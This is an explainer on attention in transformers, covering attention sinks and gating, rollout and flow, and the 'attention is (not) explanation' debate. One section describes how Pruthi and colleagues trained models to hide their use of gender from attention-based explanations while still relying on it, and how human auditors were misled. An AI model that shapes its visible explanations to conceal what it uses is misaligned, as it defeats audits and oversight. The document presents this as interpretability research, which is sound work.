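Some researchers have proposed that sinks hold a summary of the text that later positions can retrieve. In a causal model, the first token can't hold such a summary, because it attends only to itself in every layer and its hidden state is therefore the same whatever follows. If every text begins with the same start token, that token's value vector is also the same in every text. A sink at a later position, or in a model without a causal mask, could hold a summary.

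In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let the start token attend to the whole prompt in one layer. All other positions kept the causal mask, and the model needed no further training. Once the start token held information about the prompt, later positions gave it less attention and ordinary prompt tokens more. Across four models that handle images and text, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over the same prompting without the change, though these gains are not much larger than the reported standard deviations. The results show that models can use information placed in the sink, but they don't establish that sinks normally contain any.

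### Adding 1 to the softmax denominator

If heads use sinks because they can't otherwise write nothing, giving them another way to do so should make sinks unnecessary. The simplest proposal, by Miller in 2023, changes the softmax to

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (1 + exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_in))

Suppose ten keys all have a score of −4. Ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.1, for a total of 1. The new formula adds 1 to the denominator. Since exp(−4) is about 0.0183, the total weight becomes 0.183 / 1.183 ≈ 0.155, and the head's output is less than a sixth as long as under ordinary softmax. If all ten keys had a score of 4, the total would be 0.998, so the change has little effect when keys match the query well.

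The number of keys still matters. With 10,000 keys at −4, the exponentials add up to 183 and their total weight is 0.995. Each of those scores would have to fall by another 6.9 to bring the total back to 0.155.

The extra 1 acts like an additional key that always scores 0 and has a value vector of zeros. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with it and found that the model still relied on early tokens. When they stored only the latest tokens plus some from the start, perplexity was 19.90 with one early token, 18.27 with two and 18.01 with four. The ordinary model scored 18.49, 18.05 and 18.05. The model with the extra 1 could have put its unneeded attention weight on the additional key, which adds nothing to the output, but training had not concentrated the weight there.

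### Learned sinks

Xiao and colleagues got better results by putting a learned token at the start of every training text. With this token and the latest 1,023 tokens stored, perplexity was 18.01, and storing more early tokens did not improve it. A learned token can have a different key in every head, whereas the 1 added to the softmax denominator is equivalent to a fixed score of 0 for every query.

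The extra key with a zero value, from the experiment by Gu and colleagues, works in a similar way. Both methods make the remaining weights easier to read by moving idle attention to a position that isn't part of the text, but neither reduces the amount of idle attention. The extra key's position contributes nothing to the output because its value is exactly zero, while the learned token may contribute something because training can give it any value.

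### Gates

A gate lets a head reduce its output after it has computed the weighted average. In the version that Qiu and colleagues recommend, the model computes a vector g_i from the hidden state at the query position, with every entry between 0 and 1. It multiplies the weighted average by g_i entry by entry, written ⊙, before applying W_O:

output at i = ((a_i1 v_1 + … + a_in v_n) ⊙ g_i) W_O

If the entries of g_i are close to zero, the head writes almost nothing, wherever it attends. Qiu and colleagues trained several versions of their 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens each:

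| Gate | Attention to the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| Separate for every entry of every head | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| Shared between heads | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| Applied to values, computed at the key position | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| The same for every text and position | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| Separate for every entry, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

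These results are good evidence for the idle-head account. The sink nearly disappears only when each head can shut off its own output depending on the query position. A gate that can't go below 0.5 barely reduces the sink. The entries of the most effective gate averaged only 0.116, so it was nearly closed most of the time.

Perplexity improved even with the gate that left the sink in place, so removing the sink can't explain the whole gain. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the non-linear step that a gate adds between W_V and W_O. The value gate also reduced the extremely large entries in the hidden states about eightfold but left much of the sink, so a sink doesn't require such large entries.

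It is less clear that sinks do harm. After training on texts of 32,000 tokens, smaller models with and without gates scored almost the same on a long-text benchmark at that length (79.8 and 79.5). When Qiu and colleagues extended both to 128,000 tokens by adjusting the rotary encoding, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. They suggest, without proof, that sinks adapt poorly to the changed encoding.

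A gate also closes only if training pushes its values toward zero. In the tiny models of Rizwan and colleagues, adding a gate reduced attention to the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%, but runs of the same model differed by more than that. The average gate value was 0.686 after 1,500 training steps. According to the same paper, Kimi K3 has gates in the layers that still use softmax attention, but its developers have not published measurements of its attention sinks.

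Gates make attention patterns look more informative, but they add another factor to each contribution, which becomes a_ij (v_j ⊙ g_i) W_O. If both entries of the gate in the three-key example were 0.01, every contribution would shrink to a hundredth of its length while the weights stayed at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Heavy attention to the first token can be a sign that a head is idle in an ungated model, but a gated head can be just as idle while attending mostly to an ordinary word.

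## What a position holds by the time it is attended to

In the first layer, a head that attends to "river" gets information only about that word. From the second layer onwards, the "river" position also holds information from other positions, because heads in earlier layers have copied it there.

If a first-layer head at "bank" gives "river" a weight of 0.8, it adds 0.8 times the transformed value of "river" to the hidden state at "bank". A second-layer head at a later word can then get information about the river by attending to "bank", even if it gives "river" no weight.

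### How much of the original token is left

Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT-base in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), using 408 examples averaging 58 tokens. They calculated how strongly each hidden state responds to a small change in each input token's vector, then divided each response by the total for that hidden state.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
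|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

A 10.7% share is still about six times what each token would have if all 58 contributed equally. Most of the rest comes from nearby tokens, though distant ones contribute more in the deeper layers. A hidden state in BERT is therefore usually a summary centred on its own token.

A small share doesn't mean that the token's identity has disappeared. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from final-layer hidden states back to input vectors, and the nearest input vector in the same example was the right one 93% of the time. (Choosing among some 58 candidates is much easier than choosing from BERT's whole vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens.)

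*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) applied the harder test, which scores the whole vocabulary, to newer models including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. A linear probe identified the token easily in the earliest layers and did worst in roughly the middle half of the network. Its accuracy partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the end. Token labels are therefore a poorer guide to what a head reads in the middle layers than they would be if the probe's accuracy declined steadily with depth.

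Hidden states for different tokens can also be very close together. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) compared sentences that differed in one token, such as 1847 and 1851, or "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen". In a model with a billion parameters, the distance between the two hidden states stayed near zero through most layers. They argue that once intermediate layers erase such a distinction, later layers can't recover it.

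Their measurements suggest that the distinction was still present, though faint, because the distances generally grew in the last few layers. In a causal model, everything before the changed token is the same in both sentences, so a later difference at the changed token's position can only come from the earlier, smaller one. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts give different hidden states. It also reports no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and shows that the exact input text can be reconstructed from the hidden states. But a head matches on only some directions of a hidden state, so information can be present at a position without affecting whether the head attends there.

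### Composition

Heads in different layers can work together, with one writing to a position and a later one using what it wrote. This is called composition. Let x_j be the vector at position j before the first head acts. If that head attends from j to an earlier position m, then, leaving out everything else the layer adds, the hidden state at j becomes

h_j = x_j + a_jm x_m W_OV

A later head, whose query-key matrix is W′_QK, now attends from position i. Since scores are bilinear, its score for j splits into two parts (ignoring normalisation and rotary encoding):

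s_ij = h_i W′_QK x_jᵀ / √d_k + a_jm h_i W′_QK (x_m W_OV)ᵀ / √d_k

The first part depends on what was already at j, and the second depends on what the earlier head brought from m. If the second part is large, position i attends to j because of a token at another position.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the later head uses the information in its keys. In Q-composition it uses the information in its queries, and in V-composition in its values. Under V-composition, the later head passes on what the earlier one copied, which adds

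a′_ij a_jm x_m W_OV W′_OV

to the output at i. Here a′_ij and W′_OV belong to the later head.

Induction heads are the standard example of K-composition. In a text that contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack", an induction head attends from the second "Barack" to "Obama". It can find "Obama" because a head in an earlier layer has stored at that position the information that the previous token was "Barack". The same mechanism works for pairs of tokens that never appeared together in training, so the attention pattern doesn't show that the head has learned to associate the two names.

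### A head that attends to the odd one out

Luger and colleagues found a more puzzling attention head in a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tokens most involved in its attention, as queries and as keys, were mostly place names, with some names of people and teams. In one text, the head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets.

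This suggested that the head avoids matches, so they wrote sentences containing one item that didn't belong. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, when one was actually foreign. In 98% of them, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with 20% expected by chance.

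To see how the head does this, they computed its queries for countries and its keys for cities in short separate sentences. They subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key, which leaves what is specific to each place. The average cosine similarities were:

| Vectors compared | Country and its own cities | Country and foreign cities |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | +0.17 | not given |
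| Query and keys | −0.47 | +0.01 |

A country and its own cities are somewhat similar in the hidden states, and W_Q and W_K turn this similarity into opposition. (Re-expressing the head's queries and keys could change the size of the −0.47, because it changes their lengths, but not the sign of any dot product behind it.)

The near-zero value for foreign cities explains why Luger and colleagues call the behaviour same-set suppression. The head lowers the scores of the country's own cities rather than specifically matching the country with foreign ones, and softmax gives the attention to what remains. If four native cities each scored −2 and one foreign city scored 0, the foreign city would get 65% of the attention shared among the five.

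### Why "Ivory" attended to "a"

One example from ordinary text didn't seem to fit. The head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87, and nothing about the word "a" explains this.

Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, and the largest came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country it mentioned. The only earlier token related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They looked for a head that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one in an earlier layer that wrote the same Zambian features. The later head matched on those features, an example of K-composition.

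They tested the explanation by changing the country in the text:

| Country or city in place of Ivory Coast | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, Zambia's capital | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The drop to 0.08 is good evidence that the head responds to whether the country matches the Zambian content at "a". The evidence for the earlier head's role is less direct, because it rests on where that head attends and what it writes. Removing the earlier head and checking whether the weight on "a" falls would test that role.

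The median of 0.27 is well above 0.08, as suppression predicts, but less than a third of the 0.87 weight from "Ivory". Being a country other than Zambia is therefore not enough to produce a weight that high.

Luger and colleagues say they only partly understand this head. It is active on some texts that have nothing to do with places. In others it attends between places in the same region, with no odd one out, and many examples are hard to classify. The direction of attention also varies. In the test sentences, the head attends from a country to the city that doesn't fit, whereas "Ivory" is itself the item that doesn't fit. They conclude that they have found one part of what the head does with places but can't cleanly separate it from the rest.

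### Attention rollout

If upper layers attend to mixtures, one remedy is to trace their attention back to the input tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of doing this from the attention patterns alone. Both average the heads in each layer into one pattern A and replace it with

Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second half stands for the hidden state that each position keeps when the layer adds its output.

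Attention rollout multiplies these matrices together, with later layers on the left. For two layers, the result is R = Â₂Â₁. Take a model without a causal mask, the tokens "river" and "bank" in that order, and the average patterns

A₁ = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.8, 0.2]]

A₂ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.1, 0.9]]

In the second layer, "bank" gives "river" only 0.1 of its attention. Mixing in the identity gives

Â₁ = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]]

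Â₂ = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.05, 0.95]]

and their product is

R = [[0.70, 0.30], [0.42, 0.58]]

Rollout therefore attributes 42% of the final state at "bank" to "river", through two paths. In one, "bank" reads the position of "river" in the second layer, which still mostly holds "river" (0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04). In the other, "bank" keeps what it read from "river" in the first layer (0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38). Nearly all of the 42% comes from the second path, which the second layer's attention weights don't show.

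### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe. It computes the most that could flow from a final hidden state back to one input token without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so its capacity is the smallest entry along it rather than the product of the entries.

From "bank" to "river", the first path carries 0.05 and the second 0.4, for a total of 0.45. From "bank" to "bank", the total is 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65. The two totals add up to 1.10 because the method calculates the flow to each token separately. In deeper networks, paths share pipes, so finding the total requires a maximum-flow algorithm instead of simple addition. The algorithm's running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the text multiplies the running time by 16.

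Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer model that read the start of a sentence and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word marker and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared these effects with the attention from the position that the model used for its answer. The average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences were:

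| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Tracing attention back to the input clearly helped in the upper layers. But ordinary first-layer weights, which apply to single tokens, did almost as well as rollout through all six layers. The improvement nearly vanished in a larger model, a compressed BERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In that model, the final-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for attention weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

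### What rollout and flow leave out

In V-composition, the information that travels from m through j to i depends on two attention weights and on the product W_OV W′_OV. Rollout includes the weights but omits the matrices. If the later head reads only directions that the earlier head doesn't write to, no information passes along this path, however large the weights are. Because rollout omits the matrices, it also counts an attention sink at its full weight even though the sink's value vector is short.

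Rollout's equal split between the attention output and the existing hidden state is also an assumption. When a head attends to a sink, the position keeps nearly all of what it had, but rollout still replaces half. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) attributes rollout's noisy results on images to the fact that it ignores both this carried-over state and the network's non-linear steps. The first criticism is slightly unfair, since rollout does include the carried-over state, but gives it a fixed share that may be far from the true one.

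Neither method accounts for feed-forward layers, which can amplify, cancel or transform what a head brought in. Averaging the heads also loses information, because a head that copies a name counts as much as an idle one. Abnar and Zuidema describe a way to examine a single head in the top layer, but it still combines all the heads in the layers below.

Rollout also can't capture K-composition, because it treats the attention weights as fixed and so can't show that one token caused the weight on another. In the "Ivory" case, "chikumbuso" mattered because it changed where a later head attended. Rollout might still assign "chikumbuso" some score, since there is a path from it through "a" to "Ivory", but that score would represent information copied along the path, not the effect on the weight.

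Abnar and Zuidema point out that causal masks also introduce a bias. Suppose a text has two tokens and the second always divides its attention evenly. Its row in Â is (0.25, 0.75), and the first token's row is (1, 0). The second token's share of its own final state is then 0.75 raised to the number of layers, which is 56% after two layers and 3% after twelve. Rollout attributes the other 97% to the first token because of the mask. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can read.

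### How rollout compares with other methods

*AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to models that generate text, and compared it with a new method that changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. On a question-answering dataset, rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the new method. On images, rollout highlighted the last two patches whatever they contained, possibly because of the causal mask. The paper describes attention flow as requiring too much computation to test on large language models.

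In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) compared explanations of BERT's classifications with the words that people had marked as important. The F1 score, from 0 to 1, rewards a method for finding those words without highlighting others:

| Method | Film reviews | Grammatical errors | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last-layer attention weights | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
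| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |

Rollout was much worse than the last layer's weights on film reviews and about the same on the other two tasks. These scores measure plausibility, which is agreement with the words people marked, and BERT may have relied on other words. They therefore don't contradict the results of Abnar and Zuidema, who tested the effect of removing words from the model's input.

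Rollout is still defensible as a description of routing. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) prefers it to gradient-based methods for this purpose because it uses the matrices that move information towards the classifier. The paper also notes that rollout doesn't depend on which class the model scores highest. For a picture of a dog and a cat, it gives the same map as the explanation for both "dog" and "cat".

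*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on 1,000 images. In a standard vision transformer, the brightest point of the rollout map fell inside a box around the object 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a random point. A method that traces the output back through both attention weights and values reached 83%. A model can also use the background, so a point outside the box isn't necessarily a wrong explanation. Rollout couldn't be applied to the other six vision transformers in the study because they lack the single summary position it needs.

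Rollout was, however, the most stable method tested on that model. When the researchers changed an image slightly, rollout's map had a relative change of 0.09, compared with 0.93 for the method that also traces values. Stability is useful only if the map is right, since a method that produced the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

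## Whether attention weights count as an explanation

The mixing of information between positions was also central to a dispute that began in 2019. Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest attention weights as the reasons for a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that this practice is misleading.

Their models were mostly recurrent classifiers, not transformers. A recurrent network runs over the text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight, and a classifier predicts from the weighted average. Each text therefore has one set of weights, whereas BERT-base produces 144 attention patterns.

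Jain and Wallace assumed that weights that faithfully explain a prediction should agree with other measures of which words matter, and that very different weights should change the prediction. In one negative film review, the model attended most to "waste", in "what a waste of time", and gave a score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same score. They argued that the two words can't both be responsible, so highlighting either one is misleading.

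### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The first is the gradient, which measures how much the prediction changes with a small change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The second is how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted.

They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of word pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a correlation of 0.37 means the same order for 68.5% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. The average correlations with attention weights were:

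| Texts | Recurrent model, gradients | Recurrent model, deletion | Simpler model, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Forum posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The simpler model processes each word separately before the attention layer, so a weight on "waste" applies to that word alone. In the recurrent model, the hidden state at "was" may hold much of the evidence from "waste". Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the low correlations, and the comparison supports that explanation.

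They acknowledge that neither gradients nor deletion gives the true importance of a word, and that irrelevant words could add noise to the correlations. Noise is unlikely to fully explain the low correlations with attention, because gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a stronger objection by Neely and colleagues, that testing one measure by its agreement with another assumes the other is nearly right. Neely and colleagues found little correlation among a range of such measures.

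### Replacing the weights

Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times to test whether different weights change the prediction. The prediction often barely changed, even when one word had started with a very large weight.

They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). Their measure of difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. For many texts, they found adversarial weights with a divergence close to this maximum. The main exception was hospital records that indicated diabetes, where changing the weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

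Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument based on adversarial weights. They pointed out that a model computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that component and chosen new weights separately for each text, so no model had produced the adversarial weights.

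Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. If a review contains both "I hated it" and "a waste of time", either phrase may be enough for a negative prediction. Moving the attention weight from one phrase to the other would then leave the prediction unchanged, and both heat maps would show a real reason for it.

Alternative weights are also easy to find because a two-class prediction depends on a single number. The new weights only have to sum to one and reproduce that number. The average film review in these experiments had 179 tokens, so these two conditions leave 177 independent ways to change the weights, as long as none becomes negative. One would therefore expect to find alternatives even if the original weights did identify the important words.

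### Tests with trained weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every hidden state the same weight. They scored both versions with F1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. On film reviews, the model with learned weights scored 0.902 and the one with equal weights scored 0.879. On diabetes, the scores were 0.775 and 0.706. On two news tasks, the difference was less than 0.01, so they excluded these tasks, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

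They then retrained the models from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary without an adversary. The weights were fairly stable for short sentences from film reviews, but varied widely for hospital records that did not indicate diabetes. Large differences between original and adversarial weights are therefore less surprising on those records. The variation is also a problem for treating the weights as explanations, since two models that differ only in their random starting points can give high weight to different words.

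To test whether the weights identify informative words, they fixed them in a simpler model that processes each word separately, then trained the rest of that model. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.888 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
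| Adversarial recurrent model | 0.700 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights helped the simpler model more than its own learned weights did, which is good evidence that the original weights are not arbitrary. On film reviews, the adversarial weights did worse than equal weights. On anaemia, the adversarial weights tied with the originals, probably because the two sets were more alike on that task.

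The adversarial weights in this table came from a model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews, this model had an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original, and its weights diverged from the original's by 0.615 on average. On diabetes, the same training setting reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.690.

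These results partly support Jain and Wallace by showing that an accurate model with very different weights can exist. The diagnostic tests whether weights point to informative words, but a model may store the information from those words at other positions. The low diagnostic score of 0.700 therefore doesn't show that the adversarial model's weights misrepresent how that model works. Its recurrent network could have moved the evidence from "waste" to the position of "was", and the model would then use that evidence by attending to "was".

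### Removing the most heavily weighted parts

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights show which hidden states matter to the rest of the model. They did not ask which words those states represent. In trained text classifiers, they set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

Serrano and Smith found that removing the hidden state with the largest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class for between 84% and 90% of documents. This is surprising because these models typically attend to ten sentences or fewer, though several sentences may each contain enough evidence for the same class.

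They also removed hidden states one at a time until the predicted class changed. Ranking the states by gradient, or how strongly the decision responded to a small change in each attention weight, usually changed the class after fewer removals than ranking them by the weights. In every model that mixed information between words before attention, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking.

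In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits the difference Jain and Wallace found between their two kinds of model. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. They did not test self-attention and note that it could behave differently.

### Does the task matter?

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay et al., 2019) argued that the results depended on the task. In text classification, training with equal weights lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average. It lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 33.9% in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and the BLEU score from 31.3 to 20.9 in translation.

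They conclude that attention is interpretable when the weights depend on a second text or on the translation so far. But the drop in the inference task has a simpler explanation. In their model, the second sentence can affect the prediction only through the attention weights on the first, so making those weights equal removes all information about the second sentence. The resulting accuracy of 33.9% is about what guessing among three answers would achieve. The drop shows that the model's accuracy depends on the weights, but not that the most heavily weighted words are the reasons for its answer.

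### Models trained to show misleading weights

The objection that no model produced the alternative weights doesn't apply to the experiments of Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They trained models to give little attention to chosen words while still using them, by adding a penalty to the training error:

−λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the total attention weight on the chosen words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if those words receive no attention and grows without limit as m approaches 1.

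One task was to decide from a biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues selected the biographies so that gender helped to predict the answer, then penalised attention to words such as "she" and "Mr". (For BERT, the figures average the attention over heads.)

| Model | Attention to gender words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, without gender information | – | 93.3% |
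| Recurrent, ordinary training | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Recurrent, with the penalty | 0.08% | 96.4% |
| BERT, without gender information | – | 95.0% |
| BERT, ordinary training | 13.9% | 97.2% |
| BERT, with the penalty | 0.01% | 97.2% |

With the penalty, both models remained more accurate than they were without gender information, so they must still have used it. The effect was larger on a task in which pronouns determined the right answer. BERT reached 72.8% accuracy without the pronouns and 99.9% with them, even though it gave them less than 0.001% of its attention.

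Recurrent models can get around the penalty by moving information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. On the pronoun task, the recurrent model still got over 99% of cases right after Pruthi and colleagues set its remaining attention to pronouns to zero. A model that couldn't move information between words made the penalised words' vectors much longer, so that a tiny weight still gave a large contribution. In BERT, the researchers blocked attention between gender words and other words so that the model couldn't move the information to another word. They did not trace how BERT compensated.

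They then showed three graduate students 50 highlighted biographies for each kind of attention, all from recurrent models. The students thought that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary weights and none with penalised weights. They rated the penalised highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, close to the 3.00 they gave the ordinary ones. Three people is a very small sample, although their answers agreed almost perfectly.

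Making the weights misleading reduced performance more in translation, where cutting attention to the matching source words from 20.6% to 1.1% lowered the BLEU score from 24.4 to 20.6. The experiments show that an auditor can't rely on low attention to gender words as evidence that a model ignores gender, especially if its developer has an incentive to hide its use. They don't show how often attention weights are misleading without a penalty that encourages this.

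### When different weights must give the same output

Different attention weights can give the same head output. Suppose a head attends to three positions whose values are the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) give an output of 0.1 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1, and the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) give 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1. A heat map of the weights would make the middle position look unimportant in the first case and dominant in the second, even though the rest of the model receives the same input in both.

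Brunner and colleagues prove that such alternatives must exist when a head attends to more than d_v + 1 positions, except in extreme cases where all the weight is on one position. Let δ_j be the change in the weight on position j. The output stays the same and the weights still sum to one if

δ_1 v_1 + δ_2 v_2 + … + δ_n v_n = 0

δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_n = 0

The first line stands for d_v equations, one for each entry of a value vector, so there are d_v + 1 equations. If n is larger than d_v + 1, there are more unknowns than equations, so a nonzero solution exists. Softmax weights are positive, so adding a small enough multiple of that solution keeps them positive. In the example, n is 3 and d_v is 1, and the solutions are the multiples of (1, −2, 1).

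For d_v = 64, alternative attention weights that give the same output must exist at any query position that can attend to more than 65 tokens. With 65 or fewer, they exist only in special cases, such as when two positions have identical value vectors, so weight can move freely between them.

The alternatives can also be very similar to the original weights. If the weights in the example were (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), all the alternatives would lie between (0.97, 0.03, 0) and (0.985, 0, 0.015). In all of them, the first position would receive almost all the attention.

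### Could the head produce those weights?

The proof covers only the averaging of values. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that a head must also be able to produce the alternative weights from its queries and keys.

Suppose the head in the example has d_k = 1, so that each score is the query times a key. If the keys are 1, 0 and 1, a query of 1.50 gives the weights (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) and a query of −2.08 gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), so the head can produce both patterns. If the keys are 0, 1 and 2 instead, the square of the middle weight always equals the product of the outer two, so the head can produce neither pattern. With these keys, the only weights that give an output of 1 are one third each.

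For a whole text, the corresponding limit is that the table of scores has rank at most d_k. Bhardwaj and colleagues took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, made 1,000 random alternative patterns for each review, and calculated the scores needed to produce each pattern. Every pattern required scores with a rank above 64, so a head with d_k = 64 could not have produced any of them.

This makes Brunner and colleagues' result less damaging to attention as an explanation, but Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights can still be non-unique. Random alternatives are unlikely to satisfy the limit, but a more careful search might find some that do.

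### Removing the part that has no effect

Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the weights that does not affect the output, and they call the remainder "effective attention". In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4).

In BERT, effective attention matched the ordinary weights in texts of fewer than 64 tokens and became less similar to them as texts got longer. Effective attention also lacked the large peak on separator tokens in the middle layers, which is consistent with the short transformed values of those tokens.

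A drawback of effective attention is that its entries can be negative and need not sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version that keeps the sum at one. In the example, this version gives each position a weight of one third. The first position in the same head therefore has an effective weight of 0 under one definition and one third under the other, so these weights depend partly on which definition is chosen.

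### Different meanings of "explanation"

Much of the disagreement came from different uses of the word "explanation". The weights record exactly how a head averaged its values, and none of these experiments contradict that. Although other weights would give the same output, we still know which ones the head used. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore regard attention as a form of partial transparency.

If an explanation only has to be plausible, attention weights can often provide one. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that this use isn't undermined by the existence of other explanations, and that only studies with people can test plausibility. Pruthi and colleagues' study shows why a plausible explanation isn't enough for an audit.

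Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for a particular prediction. For recurrent classifiers, the low correlations and the removal experiments are fairly strong evidence that attention weights don't reliably identify those words. The adversarial weights chosen separately for each text add little evidence, for the reasons Wiegreffe and Pinter gave. Attention weights are more reliable in models that don't mix information between words before applying attention, but in a transformer, the inputs to every layer after the first are already mixed.

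A stricter requirement is that only one set of weights be compatible with the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter's own adversarial models show that attention fails this requirement. But a prediction can have several sufficient reasons, so a method could fail the requirement and still correctly identify one of them.

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the dispute, also distinguishes explanations of single decisions from explanations of a model's general behaviour. Attention has a better record on general behaviour. For example, Clark and colleagues found BERT heads that follow particular grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its direct object. Such findings describe what a head usually does, but don't show whether it affected a particular prediction.

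### What later work tested on transformers

The 2019 experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because most used a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. Of the 22 works in Bibal and colleagues' overview that list an architecture, only nine include a transformer. Several of those nine study BERT or a smaller version of it as a text classifier, as Pruthi and colleagues did.

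Vig and Belinkov's work on GPT-2 is one of the few such studies of a model that predicts the next token. According to *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), they found that attention followed grammatical relations most closely in the middle layers. Like the work of Clark and colleagues, their study concerns the model's general behaviour.

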